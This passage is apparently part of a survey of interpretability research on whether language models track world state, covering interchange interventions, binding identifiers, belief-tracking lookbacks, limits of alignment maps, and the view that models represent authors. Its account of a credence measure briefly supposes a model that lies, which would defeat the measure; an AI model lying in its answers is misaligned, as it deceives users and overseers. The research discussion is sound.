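and answers "true" if h₁ + h₂ is greater than 1.8. This is correct for all four inputs. Take p = 0, q = 1 as the base, with activation (−0.34, 0.94), and p = 1, q = 1 as the source, with activation (0.60, 1.28). Copying p from source to base should make the answer true. Swapping h₁ alone gives 0.60 + 0.94 = 1.54, so the network still answers "false". After a rotation by 20° in the opposite direction, the two coordinates are exactly p and q. Swapping the first of these and rotating back gives (0.60, 1.28), with a sum of 1.88, and the network answers "true". The first swap failed only because it followed the wrong axis.

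The usual score is *interchange intervention accuracy*, the share of pairs on which model and program agree after the same swap:

IIA = (1/n) Σᵢ 1[ Model(baseᵢ, X ← sourceᵢ) = Program(baseᵢ, X ← sourceᵢ) ].

Here X is the variable, and 1[…] equals 1 if the two outputs are the same and 0 otherwise.

Even a perfect score doesn't show which variable a subspace holds. Geiger and colleagues fine-tuned BERT, a 2018 model, to judge whether one sentence follows from another when the two differ by one word, with "taxi" in one and "car" in the other, for example. They found a subspace that behaved like the variable "the first word entails the second" with 100% accuracy. But a second rotation split it into parts that held the identities of the two words, with 97 to 98% accuracy. The apparent entailment variable was a pair of words, from which later layers could compute the relation. In a small network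 that compared pairs of objects, by contrast, the same check could not split the variable "these two are the same", so that network probably did compute the relation. A subspace for "the passport is in the suitcase" would need this check too.

*Interpretability at Scale* (2023) later adapted the method to larger models. It used training to set the size of the subspace as well, and applied the resulting method to Alpaca, a chat model. Swaps can also produce activations unlike any that occur on real input. *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks* (2025) examines this problem, which a later section discusses.

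### Binding identifiers

To answer the passport prompt, a model has to track which object belongs with which place. Feng and Steinhardt (2023), in *How do Language Models Bind Entities in Context?*, studied this problem with prompts that place two people in different capitals, for example Alice in the capital of France and Bob in the capital of Thailand, followed by a question about where Bob lives. They proposed that the model gives both members of a pair the same tag, a *binding identifier*, and answers by finding the country whose tag matches the person's. The tag doesn't depend on the words, so any country could have the first pair's tag.

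They first swapped whole activations. When they replaced the activations at "France" with those at the first country of another prompt, the model assigned the new country to Alice and did not change Bob's. When they swapped the position information of the two names, the answers hardly changed. So the tag was not just the token's position in the prompt, although moving a country to a later position made it a somewhat more likely answer for both people.

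Feng and Steinhardt then tested whether the tag is a vector that the model adds to the activation:

activation at country a in pair k = f(a) + b(k).

If this is right, subtracting the average activation at first countries from the average at second countries cancels f and leaves b(2) − b(1). Adding this difference at the first country and subtracting it at the second should swap the tags without changing the countries. The same method works for names. In LLaMA-30B, a 2023 model, the effect was almost total. The table gives the share of answers that were correct for the unedited prompt.

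| Edit | Question about the first person | Question about the second person |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.99 | 1.00 |
| Exchange tags at the countries | 0.00 | 0.03 |
| Exchange tags at the names | 0.00 | 0.01 |
| Exchange tags at both | 0.97 | 0.99 |
| Random vectors of the same length at the countries | 0.98 | 1.00 |

The fourth row is the most convincing. Either edit alone ruins the answers, but the two together cancel out, as they should if the model only checks whether the tags match.

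The tags also worked across templates. In a test with three pairs, the team erased the capitals task's own tags, and vectors from prompts about coloured shapes then restored accuracy to 71%. Vectors from the capitals task itself restored it to 88%, and chance was 33%. Vectors from a task whose attributes span several tokens restored it to only 47%. In one question-answering task, the models bound the pairs in some other way.

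Later studies revised ideas about what the tag contains. *Representational Analysis of Binding in Language Models* (2024) found a subspace that mainly encodes order, meaning whether an entity or attribute came first, second or third, and showed that editing this subspace changes the binding. This *ordering identifier* is similar to K in the passport program. *Mixing Mechanisms* (2025) found that order alone becomes unreliable as the prompt lists more pairs. Models then also use a lexical mechanism, which finds an entity through the word bound to it, and a reflexive one, which points directly to the entity.

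### Pointers and contents in stories about belief

*Language Models Use Lookbacks to Track Beliefs* (Prakash, Shapira and colleagues, 2025) gives the fullest account so far of how a model solves such a task. It introduces a dataset called CausalToM, after "theory of mind", the ability to work out what others think. In a typical story, Bob fills an opaque bottle with beer and then Carla fills an opaque cup with coffee. The prompt asks "What does Bob believe the bottle contains?", and the right answer is "beer". For the cup, the right answer is "unknown", because the instructions limit each character's beliefs to actions that the character performed or could observe. In other versions, Bob can observe Carla's actions, so the right answer for the cup is "coffee". The stories draw on four templates, 103 names, 21 containers and 23 contents.

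Of the 15 models the team tried, only three, all from 2024, were right more than 80% of the time both with and without sentences about who can see whom.

| Model | Without visibility sentences | With visibility sentences |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct | 96% | 91% |
| Llama-3-70B-Instruct | 95% | 92% |
| Llama-3.1-405B-Instruct | 88% | 97% |
| OLMo-2-32B-Instruct | 81% | 68% |
| Gemma-3-27B | 53% | 39% |
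| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 72% | 31% |

The team worked mainly with Llama-3-70B-Instruct, which has 80 layers, and ran each experiment on 80 pairs of stories that the model answered correctly.

Prakash and colleagues' hypothesis borrows the idea of a pointer from programming. A pointer holds the location of a piece of data instead of the data itself. According to the hypothesis, the model first marks each character, container and drink as the first or second of its kind. At the word "beer", it stores the drink's own mark, called the *payload*, and copies of Bob's and the bottle's marks, which together serve as an *address*. When the question mentions Bob and the bottle, the model also copies their marks to the last token of the prompt, where they form a *pointer*. The model then matches the pointer to the address at "beer" and retrieves the payload, "first drink". That mark becomes the pointer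 for a second search, which retrieves the word "beer". Prakash and colleagues call each search a *lookback*.

Attention steps are well suited to this. In an attention step, the weight that position t gives to an earlier position s is proportional to

exp(qₜ · kₛ / √d),

where the model computes the query qₜ from the activation at t and the key kₛ from the activation at s, and d is their length. If the pointer shapes the query and the address shapes the key, a match makes the product large, and the step copies information from s to t.

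The experiment that separates pointer from content follows the same logic as the passport swap. In one example, the right answer to the base story is coffee, its second drink. The source story reverses the order of the characters and containers and uses new drinks, so that its right answer is tea, the first drink. The team copied the activation at the prompt's final colon from source to base, one layer at a time. When they copied it at any layer from 34 to 52, the model answered "beer", the first drink of the base story and the wrong answer to both prompts. After layer 56, it answered "tea" in all 80 pairs. So the activation at the colon carries something like "the first drink" in the earlier layers and the drink itself only in later ones.

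A second experiment tested the addresses. The source was the same story with its two sentences in the opposite order. The team replaced the activation at each drink with the activation at the same word in the source, which changed the order marks but not the words. Between layers 33 and 38, this made the model switch to the other drink. A third experiment swapped the activations at the characters and containers. The answer switched again, between layers 20 and 34, when the team held the activations at the drinks fixed, but mostly stayed the same when it let them update. The hypothesis predicts this too, because the pointer and address then change together and still match.

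| Layers of Llama-3-70B | Position in the prompt | Information there |
|---|---|---|
| 20–34 | characters and containers | their order marks |
| 33–38 | drinks | copies of those marks, and the drink's own mark |
| 34–52 | final colon | order mark of the correct drink |
| after 56 | final colon | the drink itself |

The visibility sentences seem to involve a third lookback. When the team copied activations from a story in which Bob can see Carla to one in which he can't, the answer changed from "unknown" to the drink. Swapping activations at the visibility sentence worked in layers 10 to 23, and swapping them at the question and answer worked after layer 31. Between those ranges, neither swap worked alone, but the two together did. This is the expected result if a pointer and an address have to match. It is less clear what this lookback retrieves, though the team speculates that it is the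 order mark of the character being watched.

Swapping whole activations gave the same overall result in the other two models. Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct used the same mechanism when there were three characters and no visibility sentences, but none of the three models could reliably solve the three-character version with visibility. In BigToM, a more varied benchmark, the steps appeared at similar layers but in different subspaces, which matters for whether such results transfer beyond templates.

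Two studies refine this account. *Belief-reality separation lives in routing over a shared value slot* (2026) distinguished the place where the model holds a value from a "router" that determines whether the answer follows the character's belief or reality, and found a route to the same value without any lookback. *Language Models Solve a Classic Theory-of-Mind Task Using Domain-General Mechanisms* (2026) compared stories about false beliefs with texts about photographs and the state of computer programs, which can also differ from how things are now. Edits with directions estimated from these other texts shifted the answers about beliefs 75 to 111% as much as edits with directions estimated from the belief stories. The variable is therefore probably a mismatch between some record and the world, rather than belief specifically. Researchers couldn't have learned this from belief stories alone,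 because the mismatch in those stories always involves a belief.

The lookback is good evidence that models do more than pick a likely drink, but weaker evidence for a world representation in the sense of the Othello board. "First drink" describes the order of the sentences, and a model could answer every question by storing which words belong together and looking them up when asked. In CausalToM, nobody empties the bottle or refills it with something else, so the stories can't show whether the model would update a stored state. The questions are also directly about the variable, so it is not emergent under the formal definition of a world model given earlier.

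### An alignment map that fits any network

All results of this kind depend on a match between a program and a network, and a match is easier to find when the researcher has more freedom in choosing what to swap. Distributed alignment search allows only rotations, but the theory behind it also permits curved, non-linear maps, as long as they are invertible. Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, proved that without further limits the test becomes empty. Under five conditions, some invertible map aligns any network perfectly with any algorithm:

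- the possible inputs are countable, as texts are;
- different inputs always give different activations at every layer;
- at every layer, some activation leads to each possible output;
- the order of the algorithm's steps can be matched to the order of the layers;
- the network solves the task.

The reason is roughly that if no two inputs produce the same activation, an activation still contains enough information to identify its input. A sufficiently complex map can use this information to identify both inputs, compute the algorithm's answer after the swap, and move the activation to a point from which the network gives that answer. The map then performs the computation that the researcher attributes to the network, much as a powerful probe might compute an Othello board by itself.

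The team also trained such maps. Their prompts introduced two people, such as Juana and Kristi, and stopped just after saying that Kristi gave something "to", so the next word should be "Juana". The algorithm had one variable, the order of the names. With a non-linear map, untrained language models with random weights reached 100% interchange intervention accuracy. A model with 410 million weights began to learn the task only around training step 3,000, but the most complex map fitted it almost perfectly at every stage of training.

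One reply is to restrict which maps are allowed. *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation* (2025) argues that a system implements an algorithm only relative to a suitable class of maps, and notes that nobody had yet found a causal variable in a pretrained large language model that needed a non-linear map. Experiments by Sutter and colleagues offer some support for linear maps, whose accuracy rose during training roughly as the model learned the task and came close to perfect only in the fully trained model. But the team could not turn this into a formal argument for linear maps, which were sometimes more accurate than the model itself on the task. They recommend a linear map where there is independent reason to expect linear encoding, and otherwise some trade-off between the map's accuracy and its complexity.

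Another check is to test the map on new words. When the training and test prompts had no names in common, the learned non-linear map failed. The theorem guarantees that a perfect map exists, but not that anyone can learn one that works on new examples.

Even linear maps can mislead, according to Sutter, Yao and colleagues (2026), in *Parasite Features*. They imagine a language model with one extra number in its activation that records whether the subject is a man or a woman and that no later layer reads. Suppose this number is −2 for "man" and +2 for "woman", and that another number determines the verb, with −1 for "is" and +1 for "are". The activations are then (−2, −1) for "the man" and (2, −1) for "the woman". If a researcher swaps the direction halfway between the two axes, taking "the man" as the base and "the woman" as the source, the formula gives

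h_new = (0.5, 0.5) + (−0.5, 0.5) = (0, 1),

and the model writes "are". The swap makes it look as if the model derives the verb's number from the subject's gender, although the model never uses gender for this. The team found such parasite features in pretrained models too, in tasks on grammatical agreement and two-digit addition. High accuracy after swaps is therefore necessary for a faithful account, but not sufficient. Nor does it single out one account, since several algorithms can fit the same network, a problem that *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once* (2025) examines.

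This objection applies less to the lookback results than to most. Prakash and colleagues did learn subspaces, but the main effects also appeared when they swapped whole activations, which requires no fitted map (P = I). The binding vectors are simple differences between averages and were not trained to produce the desired answer. However, a whole-activation swap also carries over everything else stored at that token, so it shows where in the prompt and in which layers a variable is stored but doesn't isolate it.

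### What a template fixes in advance

A template makes a swap possible partly because it fixes the order of the sentences. In CausalToM, every story has a first and a second character, container and drink, so a mechanism based on order can always succeed. In the original passport story, the passport appears in the drawer and then in the suitcase, Maria reappears as "she", and the last sentence refers to everyone's belongings as "everything". It isn't clear what the ordering identifier of the passport's location would be.

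The slots for names and objects also line up across prompts, so a researcher can copy the activation at the drink in one prompt to the position of the drink in another. This is easiest when each filler is a single token, as in the capitals task. Two paragraphs from different novels have no such matching positions.

The researcher chooses the list of variables as well. The program for CausalToM has variables for characters, containers, contents and who can see whom. It has none for whether Bob might smell the coffee or guess what Carla usually pours, and the word "opaque" and the instructions at the top of the prompt are there to rule out such inferences. A model that draws them anyway gets the answer wrong, and the experiments include only stories that the model answers correctly. The results therefore describe how the model succeeds on these stories and don't cover how it handles other inferences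 a text might suggest.

Finally, the template ensures a single right answer both before and after the swap. The question asks for one drink, and the instructions specify "unknown" for everything else. Even BigToM was too loosely structured for most of the experiments. Prakash and colleagues describe one of its stories, in which someone opens a gate and the released water causes a flood. If the gate stays closed, the rest of the story no longer makes sense. An interchange intervention needs a second story that differs in the relevant fact and is still coherent, and natural text rarely comes with one.

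## Third approach: tests on text that people wrote

The claim that language models keep track of the world is about what happens when a model reads a letter, a news report or a novel. An experiment on beakers or capitals supports it only if the result carries over to such texts. Checking this requires testing models on such texts, so researchers will eventually have to deal with the problem of scoring edits in natural text.

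The best argument for accepting a weaker answer key is that, over many passages, it can be enough to know only the direction in which an edit should move the output. Suppose edits to 200 passages had no real effect and each output was equally likely to drift either way. The chance that 130 or more would move in the right direction is less than 1 in 10,000. But averaging removes only random error, so a confound that pushes every output the same way would remain even with 20,000 passages.

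Natural tasks may also be easier to study. *When Models Manipulate Manifolds* (Gurnee, Ameisen and colleagues, 2026) recommends studying tasks that come up naturally in training rather than tasks that seem natural to researchers, because a model that does something consistently well is more likely to have a clean mechanism for it.

The studies below use something else in place of the recorded world state. Most of them also use text that differs in some way from what people wrote for their own purposes.

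### Sentences that differ in one word

In "Paul tried to call George but he wasn't successful", most readers take "he" to be Paul. If the last word is "available", they take it to be George. Grammar allows both readings of both sentences, so readers have to use what they know about phone calls. Researchers call such a pair a Winograd schema. People largely agree on who "he" is, so their judgments can serve as an answer key.

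Yamakoshi, McClelland and colleagues (2023), in *Causal interventions expose implicit situation models for commonsense language understanding*, used 200 such pairs to look for a *situation model*, the psychologists' term for a reader's mental picture of what a text describes. They worked mainly with ALBERT, a model that fills in blanks and can use the words on both sides of them. They put a blank in place of "he", ran both sentences, and swapped the activations at one word in one layer. The measure of success was the change in the odds:

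E = [P(Paul) / P(George)] before the swap ÷ [P(Paul) / P(George)] after it.

If the model favours Paul by 3 to 1 before the swap and George by 2 to 1 after it, E is 6. Nobody can say how large E ought to be, only that it should be above 1 wherever the activation carries information that favours the right person.

In the first layers, swaps at the changed word had a large effect because they amount to changing the word. Swaps began to have an effect at layer 6 of 12 for the blank, layer 7 for the rest of the sentence, and layer 9 for the two names. In the sentence about Paul and George, early effects appeared at "tried to call" and at the comma.

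In one control, the sentences differed only by a synonym, such as "accessible" for "available", and the swaps had no significant effect. In the other, the verb alone determined the answer. The sentence began "They tried to call George but", followed by a blank and either "weren't" or "wasn't", with the final word also blanked out. Here the swap at the blank had the largest effect from about layer 7 on, whereas in the original pairs, swaps at the names still had a larger effect than swaps at the blank as late as layer 11. The model seems to pass a verb's number fairly directly to the blank, but to combine a word like "successful" with other parts of the sentence first.

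That is some evidence for a situation model, but Yamakoshi and colleagues doubt it is enough. A model could have learned that pies are more often tasty than boats, and use that to choose between "pie" and "boat" without representing the situation. They checked whether the changed word's initial vector was closer to the right name, and this explained only 9 or 10 of the 63 pairs that ALBERT solved. The check rules out the crudest shortcuts, but probably not all of them. Choosing between two people may also take only a very small situation model, such as a link between trying and succeeding.

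The model also solved only 63 pairs, or 31.5% of the total, where solving a pair means preferring the right person in both sentences. People reached 94.1%, and the March 2023 version of GPT-4 reached 51%, or 67.3% when it reasoned step by step. The edits therefore show how one older model succeeds on the minority of pairs it can solve.

These sentences are also not quite natural text. Crowdworkers wrote most of them to test machines. The larger of the two source collections had 1,361 complete pairs, but only 162 met the team's requirements, which included a fixed order for the names, the blank and the changed word. The team also adjusted some wordings so that both sentences in a pair had the same number of tokens. Matching positions in this way made the sentences somewhat more like a template.

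### Reviews that people rewrote

With longer texts, researchers can ask people to write the second version. *CEBaB* (Abraham, D'Oosterlinck and colleagues, 2022) started with 2,299 restaurant reviews that customers had posted on the booking site OpenTable, not written for research. Crowdworkers then rewrote each review as if one aspect of the visit (the food, service, ambiance or noise) had been different and everything else the same. In a simplified example, a review that praises the lobster and the decor but complains of a rude waiter becomes one that still praises the decor but complains of terrible lobster and a rude waiter. This brought the collection to 15,089 texts. Five people rated each text from one to five stars.

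The edit here is to the text, and the activations change only because the model reads something else. For a model N that predicts the number of stars, the effect of an aspect is

effect = N(rewritten review) − N(original review).

The human ratings are a standard for this effect. The table shows the average change in stars when an aspect goes from negative to positive, for the human raters and for a version of BERT trained to predict ratings.

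| Aspect | Change in human rating | Change in BERT's prediction |
|---|---|---|
| Food | 1.84 | 1.90 |
| Service | 0.98 | 1.42 |
| Ambiance | 0.93 | 1.27 |
| Noise | 0.72 | 0.75 |

BERT ranks the four aspects as people do, but it reacts about 45% more strongly to service. Comparisons like this are unusual in natural text because they check the size of an effect as well as its direction. But they don't show that BERT represents the quality of the food, because a model that only responded to "terrible" near "lobster" could produce the same numbers.

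The rewrites can, however, be used to check edits to activations. If an edit changes the model's representation of the food from good to bad, the model's output on the original review should match its output on the rewritten one. The researcher doesn't need to know the right number of stars, only how the model responds to the rewrite. The test depends on how well people can change one thing at a time. Raters confirmed that 99% of the rewrites achieved the intended change, but the rewriters often had to alter much of the review, and nobody rated properties such as tone or length.

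Good rewrites are also rare. When *MCCE* (2024) appeared, CEBaB was apparently still the only dataset of its kind whose rewrites people had checked.

### When nobody can rewrite the text

Some changes are too hard to make in the text. *CausaLM* (Feder, Oved and colleagues, 2021) gives the example of a newspaper commentary on Donald Trump. Suppose a classifier labels it negative, and a researcher wants to know whether the politician or the adjectives caused that label. The researcher could delete the adjectives, but replacing the politician is much harder, because a piece about someone else would discuss other events, mention other people and probably use other adjectives. Deleting the name wouldn't work either, since the rest of the article would still reveal whom it is about.

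Their solution was to edit the representation and leave the text alone. They continued BERT's training with a loss of roughly this form:

loss = L(language) + L(control) − λ · L(target).

Each L measures the network's error on a task. The minus sign trains BERT to produce activations from which a classifier can't recover the target, here the adjectives. The control term trains it to keep information about a related concept, such as the politician, and λ sets how much weight removing the target gets. The researcher then trains one classifier on the original BERT and another on the altered one, and adds up the absolute differences between their output probabilities to get the effect. If the first gives (0.7, 0.2, 0.1) for three classes and the second gives (0.5, 0.1, 0.4), the effect is 0.2 + 0.1 + 0.3 = 0.6.

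This edit changes the weights, so it compares two models instead of intervening in a single run of one model. It can remove a concept but can't change its value, for example from bad food to good food. The method is most useful where matching texts are hard to write, but its results are also hard to check without those texts. Feder and colleagues built matching texts for three of their four test cases, for instance by deleting every adjective from product reviews, so that "It's a lovely table" became "It's a table". For the fourth, the topic of a review, they could not produce realistic rewrites, so they had no true effect to compare their estimate with.

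CEBaB later allowed a test against human rewrites. Abraham and colleagues compared CausaLM and several other methods with a simple baseline, which finds another real review with the desired combination of aspects and uses the model's output on that review. Almost no method beat the baseline, though iterative nullspace projection, which repeatedly trains a linear classifier for a concept and deletes the direction it uses from the representation, tied with it on whether the effect was positive or negative. The comparison was somewhat unfair, because the baseline used predicted labels for all four aspects and was told which change to make, while the two methods that edit representations were not. The result is still a reason for caution about editing representations in text without a matching rewrite.

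Guerner, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *A Geometric Notion of Causal Probing*, improved on such edits by replacing the deleted part of an activation with the corresponding part from a text that has the desired value. To find the right direction in GPT-2 and Llama 2, they first used the activation at the end of each review, and erasing the concept worked poorly. It worked better after they added a prompt such as "The food was". As with the passport, the variable was easier to edit once the prompt asked for it. (They also tested edits to grammatical number on Wikipedia sentences, which bear on whether an edit can change one variable alone. Another line of work turns an edited activation back into text so that a person can read what changed.)

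### Counting the characters on a line

Some variables, such as the number of characters on a line, have an exact value in any document. Gurnee and colleagues studied how Claude 3.5 Haiku, a 2024 model, decides when to start a new line in text with a fixed line width, such as old emails and court rulings. The model receives only tokens, with no indication of how many characters each one contains, so it can't see when a line is full as a person can. To predict a line break, it has to count the characters on the current line, estimate the width from earlier lines, and compare the remaining space with the length of the next word.

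The team took varied prose, removed its line breaks and inserted new ones at widths from 15 to 150 characters. This kept the wording natural while letting the researchers control the layout. A linear probe recovered the character count almost perfectly after about the second layer (R² = 0.985), but this result was misleading because the model doesn't store the count along a straight line. The average activations for the 150 possible counts form a twisting curve, and six dimensions capture 95% of their variation.

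One test passage has a width of 50 characters and breaks off after 42, where the next word should be "aluminum". With its space and full stop the word needs ten characters, so the model should start a new line. To make it act as if the count were c, the team replaced each activation a with

a′ = a − μ₄₂ + μ_c,

where μ_c is the average activation at count c. They did this in three early layers and also shifted the count at the preceding word, so that the two positions stayed consistent. Simple arithmetic gives the answer key: with a count of 40 or less the word fits, and with a higher count it doesn't. Editing only the six-dimensional part was enough to change whether the model broke the line. Deleting that part had a large effect on the model's predictions only where the next token was a line break, so the edit did little damage to anything else.

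The model apparently estimates the count from cues, and a misleading cue can throw the estimate off. In files that list changes to computer code, the string "@@" marks the start of a section, where it makes sense to restart the count. When the team inserted "@@" into the passage about aluminum without changing the length of the line, some of the attention heads (the parallel units of an attention step) that normally attend to the last line break also attended to "@@", and the model no longer predicted the break reliably. Most of the 180 two-character strings the team tried had only a moderate effect.

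This is the only study here that combines a pretrained model, ordinary prose, an edit to activations and an exact answer key. But the character count is a property of the text, not of the events it describes. If Tom had left the passport in the drawer and the writer had used words of the same length, every count would be the same. This is also why the answer key is exact, since counting characters requires no judgement about what the writer left unsaid.

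For a language model, the page is arguably part of the world. Gurnee and colleagues describe the early layers as a kind of perception, and compare the count to the cells in a mouse's brain that respond to the mouse's position. Under the formal definition given earlier, whether the count qualifies as a world representation depends on which functions are considered simple. A few lines of code can compute it from the tokens, but a linear function can't, because it can't find the last line break. Either way, the study shows that a model trained on natural text can build a variable nobody labelled and rely on it, but not whether models do the same for the events in a story.

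The study's first attempts, which used only probes and swaps, made little progress because the team was looking for the wrong quantities. The team found the right ones only after splitting the activations into millions of component features. For a variable less clearly defined than a character count, a failed edit may mean only that the researcher guessed the wrong variable.

### Emotions in stories, facts in conversations

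Two studies from 2026 come closer to testing representations of what a text describes. In *Stories in Space*, Bigelow, Sarfati and colleagues (2026) studied the mood of a story. After each sentence, they asked Llama-3.1-8B to rate how happy, sad, angry, surprising, frightening or disgusting the story was from 0 to 10, and averaged the possible ratings, weighted by probability. A linear probe could predict these ratings from activations on the story alone, before any question, with a typical error of 0.09 on a scale from 0 to 1.

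The team intervened on activations by adding a vector for one emotion, then measured how the ratings changed. Vectors taken from the probe had no lasting effect when added in a single layer, because later layers reversed the change, much as the flipped disc in Othello returned to its old colour. They worked when added in seven layers at once. Vectors computed as the difference between two averages worked in one layer.

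Adding the sadness vector also raised the ratings for anger and lowered those for happiness. The distance between two emotions on a map built from the model's ordinary ratings partly predicted the size of these side effects (r = 0.65). In a synthetic world, a researcher could tell whether a side effect is an error. Here, it might be a failure to change one variable alone, or it might be correct, since sadder stories often contain more to be angry about. Because the test is scored against the model's own ratings, it can show that the vector controls what the model reports, but not that the report is correct. The stories were also machine-written, and the ratings apply to a whole story rather than to any character or object in it.

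In *PRAGWORLD*, Vashistha, Bibhuti and colleagues (2026) used conversations in which people mention, for example, who left which fruit in which room. The researchers made a small change, such as swapping "oranges" and "watermelons" or replacing "and" with "or", and asked a yes-or-no question before and after the change. Two of them had to agree on each item in the 500 conversations altered by hand. Even so, some answers rest on convention. If someone says that "some" grapefruits are in the playroom, the answer key is based on the assumption that not all of them are, although the sentence doesn't strictly imply this.

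The models, all from 2023 and 2024, often failed to follow the changes. Llama-3.1-8B answered 72% of the altered conversations correctly, but it got an original and all its altered versions right only 49% of the time, the best result of any model before further training. However, much of the material is not fully natural. A grammar generated one of the two source collections, and GPT-4 wrote the conversations behind another 2,114 altered versions.

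This study intervened on activations in two ways. In single examples, the team copied activations from the altered conversation into the original at matching positions and measured how much the probability of the altered conversation's answer rose. In one version of Phi-3.5-mini, copying had little effect up to layer 16 and a large effect at layer 17. The team also switched off the MLP step in one layer at a time and measured accuracy on the whole dataset. In the same model before further training, accuracy fell when the MLP step in layer 2, 9 or 16 was off, and rose for seven other layers. Neither intervention targets a variable such as the location of the oranges, so the results show which layers matter for the answers but not what those layers represent.

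### What each substitute can certify

Variables closer to the situation in the text tend to have less reliable answer keys. The character count can be known exactly, but it has no connection with the story. For a story's mood, the answer key comes from the same model that is being tested.

| Substitute for a known state | What the researchers edited | What a success can certify | What it can't certify |
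|---|---|---|---|
| Pairs of sentences with different referents | activations, swapped at one word | where information that decides the referent affects the answer | that this information forms a picture of the event, or how large the effect should be |
| Reviews rewritten by people | the text | how much one aspect of the visit changes the output | that the model has an internal variable for that aspect |
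| A model trained to forget a concept | the weights | that the output depends on whatever the training removed | that the training removed only that concept, unless matching rewrites exist |
| Quantities computed from the page | activations, in a small subspace | that the model computes a specific variable and uses it | anything about the situation the text describes |
| The model's own ratings of a story | activations, by adding a vector | that a direction controls what the model reports | that the report is right, or that a side effect is wrong |
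| Answers to altered conversations | whole activations, or the MLP step of a layer | which layers matter for the answer | which variable those layers hold |

A version of the passport test would need to combine parts of the studies in several rows. People could rewrite a story so that Tom never moves the passport. A researcher could then edit only the passport's location in the original and compare the model's continuations with those it gives for the rewrite. None of these studies has done this for an object's location in a story that somebody wrote for its own sake.

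## The objection that a text-trained model has no single world

Each of these approaches looks for *the* world state inside a model. According to one objection, a model trained on human text has no reason to contain a single world state. Its training documents come from millions of authors who lie, make mistakes, invent stories and disagree with one another. A medical journal and a forum post about miracle cures describe the human body as working in different ways. To predict either document well, a model has to continue it as its author would have, whether or not the author was right. Tracking what the speaker believes always helps with this, while tracking what is true helps only where the author knew the truth and meant to tell it.

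If models mainly represent what speakers believe, an edit to "the" location of the passport doesn't specify whose account of it has changed, so nobody can say what a model should output after the edit.

### A model of authors

*Language Models as Agent Models* (Andreas, 2022) illustrates this view with an encyclopedia whose authors disagree. A third of them believe the propositions on a list A, a third believe those on a different list B, and the rest believe everything on both lists, even where the lists contradict each other. Each article consists of ten propositions that its author believes. Andreas trained a small recurrent network, an older design than the transformer, on 10,000 of these articles with no information about who wrote each one.

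The best such a network can do is to work out who is probably writing and predict accordingly:

P(next | text) = Σₐ P(a | text) · P(next | a),

where a stands for a type of author. Suppose the two lists are equally long and share no propositions. If the first line of an article comes from list A, the author is an A believer with probability 2/3, and after five such lines the probability is 97%. Truth appears nowhere in this formula.

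A linear probe on the network's activations at the fifth token identified the type of author 98% of the time. If each proposition is one token, an ideal reader would do about equally well, because an author who believes everything writes five lines in a row from the same list only about one time in sixteen. Andreas also intervened by starting the network from the average activations for articles by A believers, which made it write like an A believer 89% of the time. This edit changed the type of author the network was modeling. According to Andreas, a model trained on conflicting authors has no beliefs as a whole, and beliefs exist only for the individual authors it models.

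In Andreas's account of real text, a person with beliefs and desires forms an intention to communicate something and puts it into words. The world affects the words only through the person's beliefs, and a liar's words may not reflect those beliefs. Andreas cites a 2017 experiment by Radford and colleagues, who trained a network on 82 million Amazon reviews. One number in its activations predicted with 92% accuracy whether a review was positive, and fixing that number at its highest or lowest value controlled whether the network wrote praise or complaints. This edit changed the reviewer's attitude rather than the product.

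A prompt can also select an author. On questions that invite common misconceptions, answers were truthful about 38% of the time after an ordinary prompt. The rate rose to 58% after a prompt that attributed the answers to a careful Professor Smith, and fell below 20% after one full of conspiracy theories. None of the prompts contained information about the questions.

The encyclopedia supports the objection partly by design, because its authors' beliefs come from arbitrary lists rather than from a world that a model could represent. On the web, most authors live in the same world and agree about most of it, including that a passport usually stays where somebody put it. A model could store such facts once instead of separately for every author. Andreas also counts the Alchemy beaker experiment as evidence that models represent beliefs. But that experiment can't distinguish representations of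 beliefs from representations of the world, because nobody in an Alchemy text is ever wrong about what a beaker contains.

### Role play

Shanahan, McDonell and Reynolds (2023), in *Role-Play with Large Language Models*, apply a similar idea to chatbots. They argue that a chatbot role-plays by maintaining a distribution over all the characters that fit the conversation so far, which they call a superposition. Each new reply narrows the distribution. In their view, the model has no beliefs of its own, though its characters can appear to have them.

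They compare this to the game of 20 questions. A person who plays the game picks an object and sticks to it. A chatbot doesn't need to pick one, because it can make each answer consistent with its earlier ones. If the player gives up and asks for the object, the chatbot names one, but regenerating that reply sometimes produces a different object that fits equally well. (A system that writes hidden notes could record an object there.) A researcher who tries to edit "the object the model has in mind" may therefore be looking for something that doesn't exist yet. Likewise, a probe whose only possible outputs are "drawer" and "suitcase" will produce one of them even if the model hasn't settled on either.

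Regenerating replies also helps distinguish kinds of falsehood. Shanahan and colleagues expect an invented answer to vary widely between attempts, and one based on outdated information to stay much the same. For example, a model trained before the 2022 World Cup final should keep naming France as the champions.

The role-play view implies little about what a researcher should find inside a network, because Shanahan and colleagues take no position on whether the network represents the characters explicitly. They also focus on models trained only to predict text. They say it is unclear how well the view holds after further training with human or AI feedback, which most chatbots go through.

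### Training toward the truth

Hofweber, Stengel-Eskin and colleagues (2024), in *Are Language Models Rational?*, accept the objection for models that have only learned to predict text, but not for all language models. Their argument rests on the idea that a belief is a representation whose standard of correctness is truth. For example, if someone falsely believes they are the head chef of a French restaurant, the belief is defective just because it is false, but imagining the same thing is not defective for that reason.

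The standard for a state inside a purely predictive model is how much it helps to predict the training text, even if the model has built a detailed picture of the world. Suppose most authors think that bulls hate the colour red. A state that represents bulls as hating red is false, but it meets this standard because it helps to predict what those authors write. So on this account, even an accurate world model doesn't consist of beliefs.

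Further training can change the standard that a model's internal states have to meet. When people rate the model's answers partly for truthfulness, and training adjusts the weights to earn better ratings, those states gain the additional function of being true. Hofweber and colleagues think that connecting a camera to the model could have the same effect, as could training text selected for its truth. They add that a model trained in any of these ways ought to be consistent, whereas a model of contradictory text need not be. They also raise doubts about their own proposal, because human raters reward what they believe to be true and a camera shows only how things look.

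To measure how strongly a model believes a proposition p, they ask it whether p is the case and compare the total probabilities of all ways to agree and all ways to disagree:

credence(p) = agree(p) / (agree(p) + disagree(p)).

If the model has a 0.6 probability of agreeing with a claim, a 0.2 probability of disagreeing, and otherwise avoids the question, its credence in the claim is 0.75. This method relies only on the model's answers when asked, so it would fail for a model that lies.

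The reply shows how a model could have beliefs of its own, but it doesn't help much with causal tests. On this account, two networks with identical weights could differ in whether they have beliefs, because one's designers selected its training text for truth while the other's text happened to be true. Editing the networks couldn't reveal this difference. Truthfulness also gives no standard for judging what a model represents about the passport if Maria and Tom are fictional, and even the most truthful model has to represent their beliefs to write their dialogue.

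### Four worlds in one story

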